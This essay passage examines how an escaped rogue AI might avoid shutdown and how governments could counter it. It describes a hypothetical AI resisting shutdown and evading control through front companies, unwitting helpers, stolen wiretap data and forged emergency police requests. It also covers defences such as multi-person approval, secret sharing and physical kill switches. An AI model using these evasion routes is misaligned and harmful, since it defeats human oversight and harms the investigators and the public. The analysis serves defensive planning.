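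The exercise is better evidence of how officials might reason than of what would happen in a real crisis. Each run lasted only two hours, and RAND adjusted the scenario between runs. In the second half, the organisers also told the players that AI agents were responsible, which real officials might never know for certain.

### An AI with a company and lawyers

The contrast between a lawful defender and a covert attacker is much weaker if the AI works through people. A company could rent servers, hire staff and open bank accounts in its own name while its managers followed an AI's instructions. Its other employees and its suppliers might not know that an AI was involved. The AI would still be hiding its role, but most of its activity would be open and legal.

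Such a company could use the law against the defenders. If a cloud provider closed the company's account, the company's lawyers could ask a judge to restore the service and demand to see the evidence, which might reveal how investigators had found the AI. Police would need probable cause to search a business that paid its bills and had broken no obvious law. Following an AI's advice is not generally a crime, so proving that an AI made the company's decisions might not be enough to show that a crime had occurred.

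A government may struggle to remove even companies it already distrusts. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a congressional investigation which found that three Chinese state-owned telecom companies had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal action against them. One network appeared in routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American phone companies. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) says the investigators' bipartisan report tied these footholds to the hack. A network's appearance in a route doesn't prove that its owner knew about the hacking, which is partly why a lawful business is good cover.

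Paid helpers can also hide who is using legitimate access. From 2020 to 2023, Christina Chapman of Arizona helped North Korean workers pose as Americans and get remote jobs at more than 300 US companies. The companies sent laptops to Chapman's home, and the workers operated them from abroad. The scheme brought in more than $17 million before investigators stopped it, and in 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. A rogue AI could recruit people for similar work without telling them who their employer was.

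Some people might help a rogue AI without being paid. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after users complained. Asking a company to keep a product they liked is very different from sheltering a rogue AI, but an AI that many people were attached to might find volunteers to store its files or campaign against its shutdown.

A lawful front also makes the AI easier for authorities to act against in some ways. A company has a registered address, bank records and employees who can testify, and a court can freeze its assets or put someone else in charge. The threat of prison has no effect on software, but it could influence the company's managers. The AI would therefore depend on people who might betray it, even as it gained legal protection.

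### Wiretaps and forged police requests

American phone companies must be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The systems they use for this store the wiretap requests, so an intruder can learn whom the authorities are watching. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reported that Salt Typhoon got into at least nine American telecom providers and breached these systems at several companies. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had copied information covered by court-ordered requests.

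A senior FBI official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the wiretap systems were only one of several targets. But they could be especially valuable to a rogue AI, because if it saw one of its own servers in a wiretap request, it could move before the police acted.

Intruders have also reached the authorities' own systems. The FBI opened an inquiry on 17 February 2026 into a breach of a network it uses to manage wiretaps, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The network held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The intruders got past its security partly by using the infrastructure of an internet provider's vendor. Officials took nearly five weeks to classify the breach as a major incident. TechRepublic's *FBI Declares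 Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* describes the breach as linked to China.

Court records are another target. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Cyberattack on FBI Systems Reveals Sensitive Surveillance Processes in Ongoing Investigations* reports that suspected Russian-linked hackers breached the federal courts' case management system in mid-2025 and reportedly tried to alter records. A rogue AI that could read a sealed warrant application would learn which computers the police knew about. In the Qakbot case, the FBI delayed notifying victims to keep such information from the botnet's administrators.

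Ordinary precautions could have prevented some of these thefts. Defense One (2025) reported that some of the flaws Salt Typhoon used dated back to 2018, and that many telecom companies had never installed the available fixes. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reported that the government received a warning four years ago that weak telecom security had created a "perilous" situation. These breaches are therefore better evidence of how exposed the defenders' powers are today than of how well a determined effort could protect them.

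Some attackers exploit the authorities' powers by pretending to be the police. In an emergency, American internet providers and other technology companies can hand over customer records without a court order. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given hackers customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in response to forged emergency requests. In November 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were using hacked government email accounts to send such requests.

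Forged emergency police requests for user data work because a company has little time to check a request when a life may be at stake. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and a hacked account at any of them can make a forgery look genuine. A rogue AI could use forged requests to identify the people investigating it. It might also send a cloud company false complaints about the defenders' accounts to try to get those accounts suspended.

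If faster powers to stop an AI required companies to shut down a customer's servers within minutes of receiving an order, the companies would have only minutes to find out whether the order was real. Digital signatures would help, since a company can check one almost instantly, but anyone who stole the signing key could issue orders that passed the check. Companies could safely act faster on orders that are easy to reverse, such as pausing a machine without deleting its data.

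### Powers that need several people

A thief would find it much harder to misuse access that no single person or password controls. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of mathematics and physics. Defenders could use those limits to block its most reliable methods, leaving only ones that might fail or expose it.

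In one example, an AI tries to intercept a message between two people. As the AI is assumed to be more capable, the defenders move their keys offline, shield their equipment against stray signals and adopt stronger encryption. Finally, they use a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Without the key, every message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so greater intelligence doesn't help the AI decide which is right.

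The AI could still try to persuade someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater think this might not work and would probably attract attention, especially if several people must approve an action. In a secret-sharing scheme, for example, any three of ten people could combine their pieces to reconstruct a key, but two pieces would reveal nothing about it.

Suppose that each person the AI approaches has a 20 percent chance of agreeing to help, a 40 percent chance of refusing and keeping quiet, and a 40 percent chance of refusing and reporting it. If the AI needs one person's help, it has about a 33 percent chance of getting it before anyone reports the attempt. If it needs three people, its chance falls below 4 percent. This assumes that each person decides independently. One convincing forged order might fool all three, so they should check it through different channels.

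*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a critique of this work, argues that people have already defeated several of the proposed safeguards. The Stuxnet worm reached computers with no internet connection, and attackers can get around encryption by manipulating people. The critique adds that repeatedly testing and improving security may take years, too slow if AI advances quickly. But it supports requiring several people to act together. It cites experiments in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and often persuaded a human gatekeeper to release it. Those experiments tested one gatekeeper at a time, so they are stronger evidence against relying on one person than against requiring several.

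Authority is also harder to steal if using it requires someone to be physically present. Gruetzemacher proposes that people keep physical emergency switches for large power systems, which no cyberattack could bypass, and that restarting a system require two people to authenticate in person. An AI would then need human accomplices at the site.

Physical access can also help defenders remove an intruder that has compromised the software they normally use. In 2024, T-Mobile spent months searching its network for signs of Salt Typhoon. Its cybersecurity chief and three colleagues then went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system (SC Media, *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*, 2026). T-Mobile largely avoided the widespread breach that other companies suffered. But the staff had to find the machine first, and this method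 would be far too slow if thousands of machines were compromised.

These protections also slow defenders down. If three officials must approve every shutdown, a rogue AI gains whatever time it takes to reach them. One solution is to let a single person pause a system briefly but require several to extend the pause or delete anything.

### What hiding costs

Every helper, payment and stolen account that a rogue AI uses to stay hidden also gives someone a chance to notice it. If each of 20 helpers had a 1 percent chance per month of exposing the AI, there would be about a 91 percent chance that at least one would do so within a year. With five helpers, the chance would be about 45 percent. The AI could limit what each helper could reveal by telling them very little, but then they couldn't do much without further instructions, which could also expose it.

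Defenders can raise these risks for a rogue AI. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, financial services and freelancing websites strictly check customers' identities or require proof that they are human. They also suggest publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AIs. These might work well on people who are helping unknowingly, particularly if the campaigns offer a reward and protection from prosecution to those who come forward.

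Hiding also limits how much hardware the AI can use. A light agent that used only 5 percent of a server's capacity might escape notice, but it would need 20 servers to do the work of one fully used server, giving defenders 20 places to find it. A large model can't reduce its demands this way, because its weights fill the chips' memory even when it is doing very little. It could choose to run only at night, when the chips' owners might be less likely to notice, but it would then lose more than half its working time.

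Slow growth helps defenders most at the beginning. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable AI escapes when it still depends on identifiable machines and has not yet set up backups. Acquiring hardware cautiously prolongs this period, while hurrying creates more evidence when defenders still have a good chance of finding every copy.

Suppose an AI starts with ten copies. After a year, it would have about 46,000 if the number doubled every 30 days, but only about 170 if caution lengthened the doubling time to 90 days. The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025, equivalent to doubling about every 230 days. Even the cautious AI would therefore increase its share of that computing power, provided it kept finding money, chips and people willing to sell to it.
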